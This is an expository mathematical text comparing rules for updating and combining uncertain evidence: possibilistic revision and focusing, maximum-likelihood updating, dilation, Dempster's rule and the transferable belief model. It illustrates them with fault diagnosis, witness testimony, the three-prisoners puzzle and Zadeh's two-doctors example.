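The technician opens the stopped machine and finds that fault a is absent. The fault must be b or c, so the degrees 1, 0.4 and 0.2 have to change. Dubois and Prade describe two numerical rules, revision and focusing, for the general case in which someone with a possibility distribution π learns that the actual state lies in an event E. After this finding, the technician still has reason to suspect b more than c under one rule but not under the other.

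Revision treats every state outside E as impossible and divides the other degrees by the possibility of E:

π(s given E) = π(s) / Π(E)

This is the division from the previous section, applied to faults instead of candidate distributions.

Focusing applies Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set. Each member P gives s a conditional probability of P(s)/P(E), and the new degree of s is the highest of these. Members that give E probability 0 have no conditional probabilities and drop out. If π(s) is above 0, the result is

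π(s given E) = max(π(s), π(s) / (π(s) + N(E)))

The two rules give these degrees:

| What the technician learns (E) | Π(E) | N(E) | Revision | Focusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 1 | 0.8 | a 1, b 0.4 | a 1, b 0.4 |
| a or c | 1 | 0.6 | a 1, c 0.2 | a 1, c 0.25 |
| b or c | 0.4 | 0 | b 1, c 0.5 | b 1, c 1 |

When fault a is absent, revision makes the technician certain of b to degree 0.5, while focusing leaves complete ignorance between b and c. Focusing does this because ruling out a has opposite effects at two corners of the credal set. It makes b certain where a, b and c have probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and c certain where they have probabilities 0.8, 0 and 0.2. Focusing has the same result whenever N(E) is 0, because its formula then gives possibility degree 1 to every state in E that was possible at all.

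Under revision, a belief can reverse more than once. At the start, "a or c" has necessity 0.6. After the technician rules out a, the opposite of "a or c", which is b, has necessity 0.5. If b is then found to be absent too, "a or c" becomes fully certain. Under focusing, the necessity of "a or c" goes from 0.6 to 0 and then to 1.

### Deriving the focusing formula

For a state s in E, Bayes' rule gives

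P(s given E) = P(s) / (P(s) + P(E without s))

This is largest when P(s) is as high as possible and P(E without s) is as low as possible. The highest value of P(s) is π(s). The lowest probability of "E without s" is its necessity. The opposite of "E without s" is "s or not E", so

N(E without s) = 1 − max(π(s), Π(not E)) = min(1 − π(s), N(E))

If 1 − π(s) is the smaller of the two, the denominator is 1 and the result is π(s). If N(E) is smaller, the result is π(s)/(π(s) + N(E)). The smaller denominator gives the larger fraction, so the formula takes the maximum of these two results.

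A single member of the credal set must reach both bounds at once. We can construct one by putting probability π(s) on s and, if the most possible state outside E has a higher degree than s, putting the difference between the two degrees on that state. The rest goes on a fully possible state. This distribution passes the α-cut test, so it belongs to the credal set. For fault c and the event "a or c", it puts 0.2 on c, 0.2 on b and 0.6 on a, so the probability of c given the event is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

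In *A new approach to updating beliefs*, Fagin and Halpern (2013) prove a more general formula for belief functions, which include necessity measures. They note that several authors had independently found essentially the same expressions, and that Arthur Dempster's 1967 paper already contained them, "lost in a welter of notation".

The same derivation works if the single state s is replaced by an event A. The upper bound depends only on the possibility of "A and E" and never falls as that possibility rises. The upper bounds therefore still obey the maximum rule, so focusing produces another possibility measure.

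With focusing, it is better to apply all the facts at once to the original degrees than to update in steps. Suppose there were a fourth fault, d, with possibility 0.3. If the technician rules out b and d together, focusing gives c a degree of 0.25. If the technician rules out b first, then rules out d using only the new degrees, c gets 0.27. This bound is looser because the degrees after the first step no longer determine the exact set of conditional distributions. Revision gives c a degree of 0.2 either way.

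### When only the order of the degrees matters

Both rules use division, so neither works on an ordinal scale. For such scales, Dubois and Prade extend the rule of raising only the best survivor from single states to events. They start from this equation:

Π(A and E) = min(Π(A given E), Π(E))

With a product instead of the minimum, the solution is revision. With the minimum, there can be many solutions, and the least specific one is:

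- Π(A given E) = 1 if Π(A and E) = Π(E), provided that Π(E) is above 0.
- Π(A given E) = Π(A and E) otherwise.

When a is absent, b therefore rises to 1 and c stays at 0.2. Any degree that rises must rise to 1, so no finding can make a fault slightly more possible.

The rule fails on infinite spaces. Suppose that state 0 has possibility 1 and that each later state *n* has possibility 0.4 × *n*/(*n* + 1). These later degrees are 0.2, 0.27, 0.3 and so on, with a supremum of 0.4 that no state reaches. We then learn the event E, that state 0 is not the actual one. Each later state is less possible than E, so its degree stays the same. But E gets degree 1 while the supremum of its states' degrees is still 0.4, so the result is not a possibility measure. Dividing by 0.4 instead gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, whose supremum is 1, as required. Dubois and Prade credit De Baets and colleagues with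 the mathematical case for using the product in infinite settings.

### Revision as maximum-likelihood updating

In terms of the credal set, revision keeps only the distributions that give E the highest probability of any in the set, then applies Bayes' rule to each. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, note that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler called this maximum-likelihood updating in 1993, since E plays the role of the data.

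For "b or c", the highest probability is 0.4. The members that reach it lie on the edge between two corners of the credal set:

| P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | P(b given b or c) | P(c given b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The upper bounds are 1 for b and 0.5 for c, exactly as under revision.

The same holds for any possibility measure with finitely many states. If A is part of E, a member P that gives E probability Π(E) gives A a conditional probability of P(A)/Π(E), which is at most Π(A)/Π(E). P reaches this limit if it puts Π(A) on the most possible state in A, Π(E) − Π(A) on the most possible state in E, and the rest on a fully possible state.

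This distribution gives both A and E their highest probabilities. According to Augustin and Schollmeyer, this is possible when, for every series of nested events, some member of the credal set reaches all the bounds at once. Possibility measures on finitely many states always satisfy this condition, but other models may not.

An example from Dubois, Gilio and Kern-Isberner (2007), in *Probabilistic Abduction Without Priors*, shows what can go wrong. A driver stuck in a traffic jam wonders whether there are roadworks ahead. Suppose a jam has probability 0.8 with roadworks and 0.2 without, and the driver has no idea how common roadworks are. We can update in three ways:

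| Method | Probability of no roadworks, given the jam |
|---|---|
| Condition every distribution | 0 to 1 |
| Keep only those that make the jam most probable | 0 |
| Divide the upper probability of "jam and no roadworks" by that of "jam" | At most 0.25 |

The jam is most probable if roadworks are certain, so the second method leaves a driver who knew nothing about roadworks sure of them. Division gives "no roadworks" a value of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is also its relative likelihood. The methods differ because no single distribution gives both "jam and no roadworks" and "jam" their highest probabilities. Dubois and colleagues also reject the answer "0 to 1", since the two probabilities of a jam carry information about roadworks.

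Augustin and Schollmeyer describe discarding all but the best-fitting distributions as a strong form of "overfitting". They discuss a compromise that keeps the members of the credal set that meet a likelihood threshold α, like Epstein and Schneider's. For the three faults, α = 1 gives revision, and the upper bound for c is 0.5. With α = 0.75, the remaining members are those that give "b or c" a probability of at least 0.3, and the bound for c rises to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. At α = 0.5, the bound reaches 1, as under focusing.

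Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, instead shrinks the whole credal set towards its best-fitting members. Shrinking it halfway also gives c a bound of 0.67. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes that people keep the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up the others. Both proposals include focusing and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases, but they need an extra input from the user, such as how far to shrink the set.

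Axioms also do not determine which rule to use, because both rules can be derived from principles about rational preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximum-likelihood updating this way, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives the rule of conditioning every distribution.

### Facts about a case and general knowledge

In *Focusing vs. belief revision*, Dubois and Prade (1997) argue that the two rules answer different questions. They distinguish factual evidence about a particular case from generic knowledge about a class of cases. Revision changes what a person knows, by adding a fact to the evidence or a new generalisation to the generic knowledge. Focusing keeps the generic knowledge unchanged and works out what it implies for cases like the present one.

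The technician's degrees could be either kind of information. They might summarise clues about this machine, such as its age and the noise it made before stopping. The absence of a is then another clue about the same machine, so revision is appropriate. The degrees might instead summarise incomplete records of all machines of this type, which show that b and c together cause at most 40% of stoppages and that c causes at most 20%. The technician then wants to know what share of the stoppages not caused by a are caused by c. The records are compatible with c causing all of those stoppages or none, so ignorance, the result of focusing, is correct.

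We can see the difference by treating the degrees as probabilities attached to nested sets of faults. The set {a} has probability 0.6, and {a, b} and {a, b, c} have 0.2 each. If these are clues about one machine, ruling out a also rules out the clue that pointed to a alone. The other two clues now point to {b} and {b, c}. Rescaling gives them probability 0.5 each, so c has possibility 0.5. If the numbers instead describe a population of stoppages, 20% of them come from a or b in unknown proportion. Almost all of that 20% might come from a, so we cannot move the whole 20% to b.

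Requiring "b or c" to have probability 1 would be the wrong way to represent the finding when the probabilities describe general knowledge. As Dubois and colleagues explain, it would mean that such events always occur, when the technician has observed only one such event. In the three-fault example, it would also contradict the records, which limit that probability to at most 0.4.

The distinction is helpful, but the technician cannot tell from the degrees alone which kind of knowledge they contain, and so has to remember where they came from. They may come from both sources, for example if the technician adjusted general records in light of the noise. Neither rule exactly fits degrees that mix the two.

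### What dividing assumes

Revision for possibility measures is a special case of Dempster's rule of conditioning, which also divides one upper probability by another. Fagin and Halpern test that rule on a well-known puzzle in which three prisoners await execution, but one, chosen at random, will be pardoned. Prisoner 1 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names prisoner 2.

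If prisoner 3 has the pardon, the guard had to name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 has it, the guard could name either of the others. Let *q* be the probability of naming prisoner 2 in that case. Prisoner 1's chance of a pardon is then

(*q*/3) / (*q*/3 + 1/3) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the chance lies between 0 and 1/2, and focusing gives exactly this range. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, the value for *q* = 1. Fagin and Halpern explain that the rule in effect assumes the guard names prisoner 2 whenever possible.

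If the guard names prisoner 3 instead, the rule relies on the opposite assumption and again gives 1/2. The prisoner's chance would therefore rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard said. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this a sure loss. Someone who set prices by these chances would sell a ticket on the pardon for 0.34 euros beforehand and buy one for 0.49 euros afterwards, losing 0.15 euros in every case.

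Another option is the geometric rule, which keeps only the distributions that give the observed event its lowest probability. It lowers prisoner 1's chance to 0 whichever name the guard gives. In the three-fault example, it would make c impossible after the technician learned "a or c", which is hard to defend.

The choice of rule doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose prisoner 1 could exchange fates with prisoner 3 after the guard names prisoner 2. Focusing gives prisoner 3 a chance of at least 1/2 and prisoner 1 a chance of at most 1/2, so the exchange cannot reduce prisoner 1's chance. Gong and Meng recommend the exchange under all three rules.

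The sure loss depends on the pardon probabilities being exact. Revising a possibility measure cannot cause a sure loss. Fault a starts with possibility 1 and keeps it after any finding that includes a. If a is the actual fault, a finding that excludes it cannot occur, so none of the trades the technician would make before the inspection or after any possible finding loses money. No combination of these trades can therefore lose money under every fault.

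Revised prices can still conflict with the original credal set. After learning "a or c", the technician would sell a ticket on c for 0.20 euros. Before the inspection, this is equivalent to agreeing to a sale that is void if the fault is b. Under the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the technician's expected gain from that agreement is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 = −0.04 euros. The original information allowed that distribution, so it did not justify the price. Focusing would require a price of at least 0.25 euros, at which the expected gain under this distribution is zero. This is why Walley's theory of coherent prices supports focusing when N(E) is above 0.

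### Dilation

Focusing has a surprising drawback too, because it can widen the bounds on a probability whichever outcome is learned. Suppose the machine has a warning light, and the technician knows nothing about when it comes on. Each combination of fault and light then has the same possibility as the fault alone. "The light was on" has possibility 1 and necessity 0, and so does "the light was off". Whichever of these the technician learns, focusing gives all three faults degree 1, and the bounds on the probability of fault a widen from 0.6–1 to 0–1.

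Gong and Meng call this dilation, meaning that the bounds on an event widen whichever answer a person receives. The bounds also widened when the gambler's opinion conflicted with the tosses, but that case doesn't meet this stricter condition because a different result could have narrowed them.

Dilation seems like a serious problem. Before looking at the light, the technician would pay up to 0.60 euros for a ticket on a. After looking, the technician would pay nothing, and knows this in advance, so it might seem better not to look. Learning whether it rained in Siena that morning would have the same effect if the technician's model left the connection between the rain and the fault completely open.

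However, no single distribution in the credal set makes a less probable in both cases. One member gives probability 0.4 to "b with the light on" and 0.6 to "a with the light off", so a light that is on rules out a, and a light that is off makes a certain. Another member reverses the two. The lower bound on the probability of a is 0 in both cases, but it comes from different members. The technician has learned something that might be important, but doesn't know whether it makes a more or less probable.

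If the technician knows that rain in Siena has nothing to do with the fault, the model should include that knowledge, which we can do by keeping only the distributions in which rain and the fault are independent. Conditioning on rain then leaves the bounds on the fault's probability unchanged, so there is no dilation. The technician may have no such knowledge about the warning light. The original bound of 0.6 applied to stoppages in general, and the records don't show that it also holds for stoppages with the light on. Dilation is therefore a mistake when the model omits something the person knows, but otherwise it is an accurate answer to a question about general knowledge.

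Rules that avoid dilation may create information instead. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler whose relative strengths are unknown. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Focusing widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule keeps heads at 1/2 and narrows the boxer's chance of winning from 0–1 to exactly 1/2. It would do the same if the witness had reported heads if and only if the boxer lost. Gong and Meng call this narrowing contraction and consider it as troubling as dilation, because if every possible report leads to 1/2, one could have adopted 1/2 without hearing a report.

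They suggest that each answer suits a different meaning of the report. The witness may have happened to see both events and noticed that the results matched. The match could have come about in many ways, so focusing is reasonable. Or the witness may know that the coin somehow decides the fight. This is a new fact about how the world works, so it makes sense to transfer the coin's probability to the boxer.

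In another example, they imagine a poll before the 2016 US election with one question about voting and one about party. Of the respondents, 40% answer both questions, spread evenly over the four combinations. Another 20% answer only the party question and 20% only the voting question, again evenly split, and 20% answer neither. These are the bounds on support for Clinton before and after learning a voter's party, which are the same for either party:

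| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Focusing | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Geometric rule | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Focusing and Dempster's rule dilate the bounds, while the geometric rule contracts them. Gong and Meng prove that, for any question with two answers, whenever either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates the bounds, the other contracts them. They also prove that focusing never contracts the bounds or causes a sure loss, but that it leaves complete ignorance about an event unchanged when the evidence has a lower probability above 0.

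Possibility measures on finitely many states behave better under revision. If an event A has possibility 1, then for any question, at least one possible answer also has possibility 1. Learning that answer means dividing by 1, which cannot make A less certain, so there is no dilation. Some answer, perhaps a different one, contains the most possible state outside A. Dividing that state's degree by a number no greater than 1 cannot lower it, so A cannot become more certain under every answer. At least one answer leaves A fully possible, which rules out both contraction and a sure loss. If A has possibility below 1, the same argument applies to its opposite.

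For the warning light, revision leaves the faults at 1, 0.4 and 0.2 whether the light was on or off. On the maximum-likelihood reading, it does this by keeping only the distributions in which the light is always in the state observed. The result seems sensible and is the one that independence would give, but the technician has no evidence that the light and the fault are independent.

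## Combining evidence: possibility, probability and belief functions compared

Finding that fault a is absent rules out some states completely. Most evidence is weaker, since a witness may be mistaken and two witnesses may contradict each other. Possibility theory, probability theory and the theory of belief functions all have rules for combining uncertain evidence, and these rules can give different answers from the same testimony.

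### Mass, belief and plausibility

A belief function is built from masses, which add up to 1. The mass of a set of states E, written m(E), is the probability that the evidence shows that the actual state is in E and nothing more specific. A mass of 0.2 on {a, b} is a weight that the evidence gives no reason to divide between a and b in any particular way, which is different from "a or b" having probability 0.2.

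The belief in an event A counts the sets that imply A, and its plausibility counts the sets that are consistent with A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(E) over all sets E inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(E) over all sets E that overlap A

The belief in an event equals 1 minus the plausibility of the opposite event, and necessity and possibility are related in the same way. If all the mass lies on single states, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability distribution. In total ignorance, the set of all states has mass 1.

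Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, contrasts two views of belief and plausibility. Dempster, who introduced the mathematics in the 1960s, saw them as bounds on probabilities. Shafer saw belief as the degree to which evidence supports an event, and this degree need not be related to any probability of the event.

Suppose the masses for the three faults are 0.6 on {a}, 0.2 on {a, b} and 0.2 on {a, b, c}:

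| Event | Sets inside it | Belief | Sets that overlap it | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | 0.6 | All three | 1 |
| b | None | 0 | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | 0.4 |
| c | None | 0 | {a, b, c} | 0.2 |
| a or b | {a}, {a, b} | 0.8 | All three | 1 |
| a or c | {a} | 0.6 | All three | 1 |
| b or c | None | 0 | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | 0.4 |

These are the necessities and possibilities of the technician's original distribution, (1, 0.4, 0.2). They match because the sets are nested. For any events A and B, the smallest nested set that overlaps "A or B" must overlap at least one of them, say A. Every larger set contains this set and so also overlaps A, while the smaller sets overlap neither event. "A or B" therefore has the same plausibility as A, which is the maximum rule.

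Conversely, plausibility obeys the maximum rule only if the masses lie on nested sets, a theorem of Shafer's cited by Dubois and colleagues. Such a belief function is called consonant. To recover the masses from the degrees, we give each α-cut the difference between its degree and the next lower one. This gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for {a}, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for {a, b}, and the remaining 0.2 for {a, b, c}.

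### What the contour function leaves out

The plausibilities of the single states make up a belief function's contour function. A consonant belief function can be rebuilt from its contour function, but other belief functions cannot. Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent conjunctive combination of belief functions*, give an example of two belief functions with the same contour. Applied to the three faults, it looks like this:

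| Set | Mass in the first | Mass in the second |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0 |

In both, a has plausibility 1, and b and c each have plausibility 0.5. The first is consonant, so "b or c" also has plausibility 0.5, and a has belief 0.5. In the second, both sets overlap "b or c", so "b or c" has plausibility 1 and a has belief 0.

Someone who keeps only the contour function and applies the maximum rule will treat the second belief function like the first, and so become certain of a to degree 0.5 with no evidence that points to a alone. As with Monney's urn, the maximum can be too low but never too high. Hose and Hanss's transformation avoids values that are too low by giving states higher degrees where necessary.

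### Two witnesses

Two people saw the machine just before it stopped, and both say the warning light was on. Each testimony is reliable with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4, the witness does not know and makes something up, so the testimony is worthless. Dubois represents such a testimony by putting mass 0.6 on what the witness says and 0.4 on the set of all states. These sets are nested, so we can also write the testimony as a possibility distribution that gives "on" degree 1 and "off" degree 0.4, which means each witness supports "on" to degree 0.6.

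The possibilistic rules combine the two distributions state by state. Taking the smaller degree for each state leaves "off" at 0.4, so "on" still has necessity 0.6. Multiplying the degrees lowers "off" to 0.16 and raises the necessity of "on" to 0.84.

Dempster's rule combines the masses. It treats the witnesses' reliability as independent, multiplies the masses for each pair of sets, and gives the product to the states the two sets have in common:

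| | Second reliable (0.6) | Second worthless (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First reliable (0.6) | On: 0.36 | On: 0.24 |
| First worthless (0.4) | On: 0.24 | No information: 0.16 |

The belief in "on" is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, as under the product rule. The testimony fails to support "on" only if both witnesses are worthless, so two independent degrees of support *s* and *t* combine to 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*).

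Now suppose the second witness says that the light was off:

| | Second reliable (0.6) | Second worthless (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First reliable (0.6) | Contradiction: 0.36 | On: 0.24 |
| First worthless (0.4) | Off: 0.24 | No information: 0.16 |

The witnesses cannot both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards the mass of 0.36 assigned to that case and divides the other masses by 0.64. "On" and "off" each get belief 0.375 and plausibility 0.625. Both possibilistic rules give each state possibility 0.4. Rescaling raises both values to 1, which represents total ignorance.

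The two approaches use the same products here and differ only in the divisor. Dempster's rule divides by 0.64, the probability that there is no contradiction, while possibility theory divides by 0.4, the height. Fua (2013), in *Deriving and Combining Continuous Possibility Functions in the Framework of Evidential Reasoning*, shows that Dempster's rule never gives a single state a higher plausibility than the rescaled product. This is because Dempster's divisor must be at least as large as the largest product, or some state would have a plausibility above 1. Fua accepts that rescaling loses information about the conflict and suggests calculating Dempster's measure of conflict, 0.36 here, alongside the product.

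Fua applies the product to a speeding case in which a radar reading conflicts with a witness who was following the car. Suppose the radar reads 100 km/h, with possibility falling linearly to 0 at 80 and 120. The witness says the speed stayed between 70 and 90, and is reliable with probability 0.7, so speeds outside that range have possibility 0.3 on the witness's evidence. A speed of 90 gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and 100 gets 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the best estimate is 90, at the edge of the witness's range. If the witness is reliable with probability only 0.4, the products are 0.5 and 0.6, and the best estimate is 100.

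Fua's comparison with Dempster's rule does not extend from single states to events. Suppose one independent report counts against fault b to degree 0.6 and another counts against fault c to degree 0.6. Both possibilistic rules give faults a, b and c possibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.4, so a has necessity 0.6. Under Dempster's rule, a is singled out only when both reports are reliable, so the belief in a is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The possibilistic rules now give the stronger conclusion. Their value of 0.6 would be correct if the reports were always either both reliable or both unreliable. If we knew nothing about how their reliability was related, the probability that both were reliable could be as low as 0.2.

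Some testimony does not fit a possibility distribution. Dubois also considers a witness who may lie. If 10% of the witness's informed statements are lies, the mass on "on" falls to 0.54 and "off" gets 0.06. These two sets do not overlap, so the masses are not nested. "On" has plausibility 0.94 and "off" has 0.46, and no normalised possibility distribution gives these values.

### What probability needs

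A Bayesian cannot answer the question from the figure of 0.6 alone. The calculation needs a prior probability that the light was on, and the probability of each statement if it was on and if it was off. These likelihoods depend on what witnesses say when they do not know, which the belief function does not specify.

Suppose such witnesses say "on" or "off" with equal probability. A witness then says "on" with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 if the light was on and 0.2 if it was off. Each independent statement of "on" multiplies the odds by 4:

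| Method | Both say "on" | One says "on", one says "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.84 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.84 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer in every case, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.1, two witnesses raise the probability only to 0.64, while Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.84. If the light is rarely on, a statement that it was on is more likely to come from a witness who made it up, so the reliability of 0.6 no longer applies once we have heard the statement. Dempster's rule keeps using 0.6 because it has no prior with which to revise it.

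We can treat the prior as another piece of evidence, with mass 0.1 on "on" and 0.9 on "off". Denœux (2020) explains in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* that Dempster's rule then multiplies each prior probability by the state's plausibility and divides by the sum of these products. This is Bayes' rule with plausibilities in place of likelihoods. The products are 0.1 × 1 and 0.9 × 0.16, so "on" has probability 0.41. The Bayesian figure was 0.64 because we assumed that uninformed witnesses say "on" only half the time. If they always say "on", Bayes' rule also gives 0.41.

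Fua also regards Bayes' rule as the simple solution when priors are available, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do without them.

### Shared sources and accumulating evidence

The two witnesses may not be independent. If both repeat what the same colleague told them, the second statement adds nothing, and 0.6 is the right degree of support. The minimum rule gives this answer because combining a distribution with itself leaves it unchanged, a property called idempotence. Under the product rule, hearing the colleague's story from ten people would raise the certainty from 0.6 to 0.9999.

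In *Information Fusion using Belief Functions*, Denœux gives non-overlapping random samples from a population as an example of distinct evidence, and the opinions of people with overlapping experiences as a counterexample. Destercke and Dubois recommend an idempotent rule when nobody knows how the sources depend on each other.

However, the minimum does not account for accumulating evidence. Ten witnesses known to be independent would still support "on" only to degree 0.6, which is clearly too low. The product rule or Dempster's rule is better in that case.

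Taking the minimum also fails to account for doubt that accumulates across premises. Dubois and Prade point out in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* that a conclusion that needs several weak premises is as certain as one that needs a single premise of the same strength. If ten independent premises each had probability 0.6, the probability that all were true would be only 0.006. One remedy they describe is to keep the whole list of weights for each proof and rank the proofs by comparing their lists. This distinguishes a proof with several weak premises from a proof with one, but it does not give a probability.

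Under the minimum rule, a conflict can also wipe out unrelated information. Dubois and Prade call this the drowning effect. Suppose the two witnesses contradict each other about the light, and a third report supports "it was raining" to degree 0.5. The minimum rule gives every combination of light and weather degree 0.4. Rescaling raises them all to 1, so the weather report is lost. The product rule gives combinations with rain 0.4 and those without 0.2. After rescaling, "no rain" has possibility 0.5, so the weather report keeps its full weight.

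Dubois and colleagues defend the minimum as the most cautious way to accept two consonant sources. They consider the belief functions that we can obtain from either source by moving mass from sets to their subsets, and which therefore respect the information in both. They argue that the least committed of these is the consonant one that gives each candidate the smaller of its degrees in the two sources.

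The argument works if we measure commitment as Denœux did for likelihoods, by the total mass on sets that contain a given group of states. For the reports against b and c, the minimum puts 0.4 on the set of all three faults, while Dempster's rule puts only 0.16 there. But the minimum also puts 0.6 on {a} alone, compared with 0.36 under Dempster's rule, so it is not cautious for someone whose main worry is being too certain of a.

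### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979 Zadeh objected to Dempster's rule with an example about two doctors examining the same patient. In the version in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), each source gives 0.9 to its favourite answer and 0.1 to the answer they share:

| | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
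| Product | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory mass of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 by itself. This gives meningitis a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

The other two theories give the same result. A Bayesian who starts with equal priors and treats the doctors' numbers as likelihoods gets a probability of 1 for meningitis, because its product, 0.01, is also the sum of all the products. In possibility theory, the optimal transformation turns the first doctor's probabilities into degrees of 1 for a tumour, 0.1 for meningitis and 0 for concussion. For the second doctor, the degrees for tumour and concussion are swapped. Combining the two sets of degrees leaves only meningitis possible, with a degree of 0.1 under the minimum and 0.01 under the product. Rescaling raises either degree to 1.

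This result is largely due to the zeros. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's favourite diagnosis, and if both are right, only meningitis remains. Suppose each doctor instead gives the other's favourite 0.01 and their own 0.89. Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule now give meningitis 0.36 and the other two diagnoses 0.32 each. The necessity of meningitis falls from 1 to 0.17 under the product rule, but only to 0.91 under the minimum rule. The minimum rule, which seemed more cautious with the witnesses, therefore gives a much stronger conclusion here.

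Zadeh blamed the normalising step. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) imagine a table with one row per individual and one column per source, where each entry is a set of possible values. They allow two sources to be combined only if the table can be filled so that each column has the right share of each entry and the two entries in every row overlap. The doctors fail this test because "tumour" overlaps neither of the second doctor's diagnoses. The contradictory witnesses also fail, because "on" fills 60% of the first column and each of those rows needs a second entry other than "off", but only 40% of the second column's entries are not "off".

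This test is convincing for a population, where every row describes a real individual who must have some value, but less so for testimony, where a contradiction may only mean that a witness is unreliable. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) answered Zadeh with a different relational model that uses conditional masses, and argued that the objection does not limit Dempster's rule in that model.

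### Alternatives to rescaling the conflict away

One reply is that the doctors' reports need discounting before we combine them. If each report has a 10% chance of being worthless, we multiply its masses by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on the set of all three diagnoses. For the Bayesian, we can mix each doctor's probabilities with 10% of a uniform distribution. The original example then gives:

| Method | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion |
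|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule (plausibility) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Bayes' rule, equal priors | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Product, rescaled | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |

Three of the methods now rank the doctors' favoured diagnoses above meningitis. The minimum rule still ranks meningitis first because it uses only the lower of each diagnosis's two degrees, and each doctor gave meningitis a higher degree than the other doctor's favourite. Discounting is sensible if there is some basis for the 10%, such as the doctors' past record. It is much harder to justify if someone chooses the figure afterwards to remove an unwelcome answer.

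Smets replied by keeping the conflict visible with the unnormalised rule, which leaves mass 0.01 on meningitis and 0.99 on the empty set. He interpreted mass on the empty set as a sign that the truth may lie outside the list, so the patient may have a fourth condition. Smets (1990) examines how conditioning depends on whether we assume such an open world, and gives axioms for using Dempster's rule with distinct evidence. The unnormalised rule gives a good warning, but it does not determine which of the three conditions to treat first.

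*Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) reviews rules that reassign the conflicting mass to other sets. Ronald Yager's rule moves all 0.99 of it to the set of all three diagnoses, so the combined result is close to total ignorance. A rule from Dubois and Prade takes each pair of contradictory sets and assigns the product of their masses to their union. "Tumour or concussion" then has mass 0.81, and meningitis has plausibility 0.19, against 0.9 for each of the other two. This preserves the doctors' shared view that meningitis is unlikely.

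Possibility theory has a rule for combining sources that contradict each other. If we assume only that at least one doctor is right, we take the larger degree for each diagnosis, which gives 1 for a tumour, 0.1 for meningitis and 1 for concussion. No rescaling is necessary, and "tumour or concussion" has necessity 0.9. However, further opinions can never lower a degree. If a third doctor knows nothing and so gives every diagnosis degree 1, every combined degree becomes 1, which represents total ignorance. Belief functions have a corresponding disjunctive rule, which assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection.

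With several sources, we can compromise between assuming that all are right and assuming that only one is. When each source simply gives the set of values it does not rule out, *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion* supports the following method. We find each group of agreeing sources that no other source can join without conflict, intersect the sets within each group, and take the union across groups. If three colleagues estimate a repair at 1 to 3 hours, 2 to 4 hours and 6 to 8 hours, the result is "2 to 3 hours or 6 to 8 hours".

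Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, notes that people still disagree about which combination rule to use, because the choice depends on how reliable and independent the sources are, which is often hard to determine. Cuzzolin suggests representing this further uncertainty with intervals of belief functions.

### The transferable belief model

*The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) distinguishes holding beliefs from making decisions. At the credal level, a belief function represents a person's beliefs, and new evidence transfers mass from sets to their subsets. At the pignistic level (from the Latin for a bet), the person converts these beliefs into a probability distribution to make a decision.

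The conversion splits each mass equally among the states in its set. For the three faults, a gets all 0.6 from {a}, half of the 0.2 from {a, b}, and a third of the 0.2 from {a, b, c}. The betting rates are therefore 0.77 for a, 0.17 for b and 0.07 for c. If there is mass on the empty set, we first remove it and rescale the rest.

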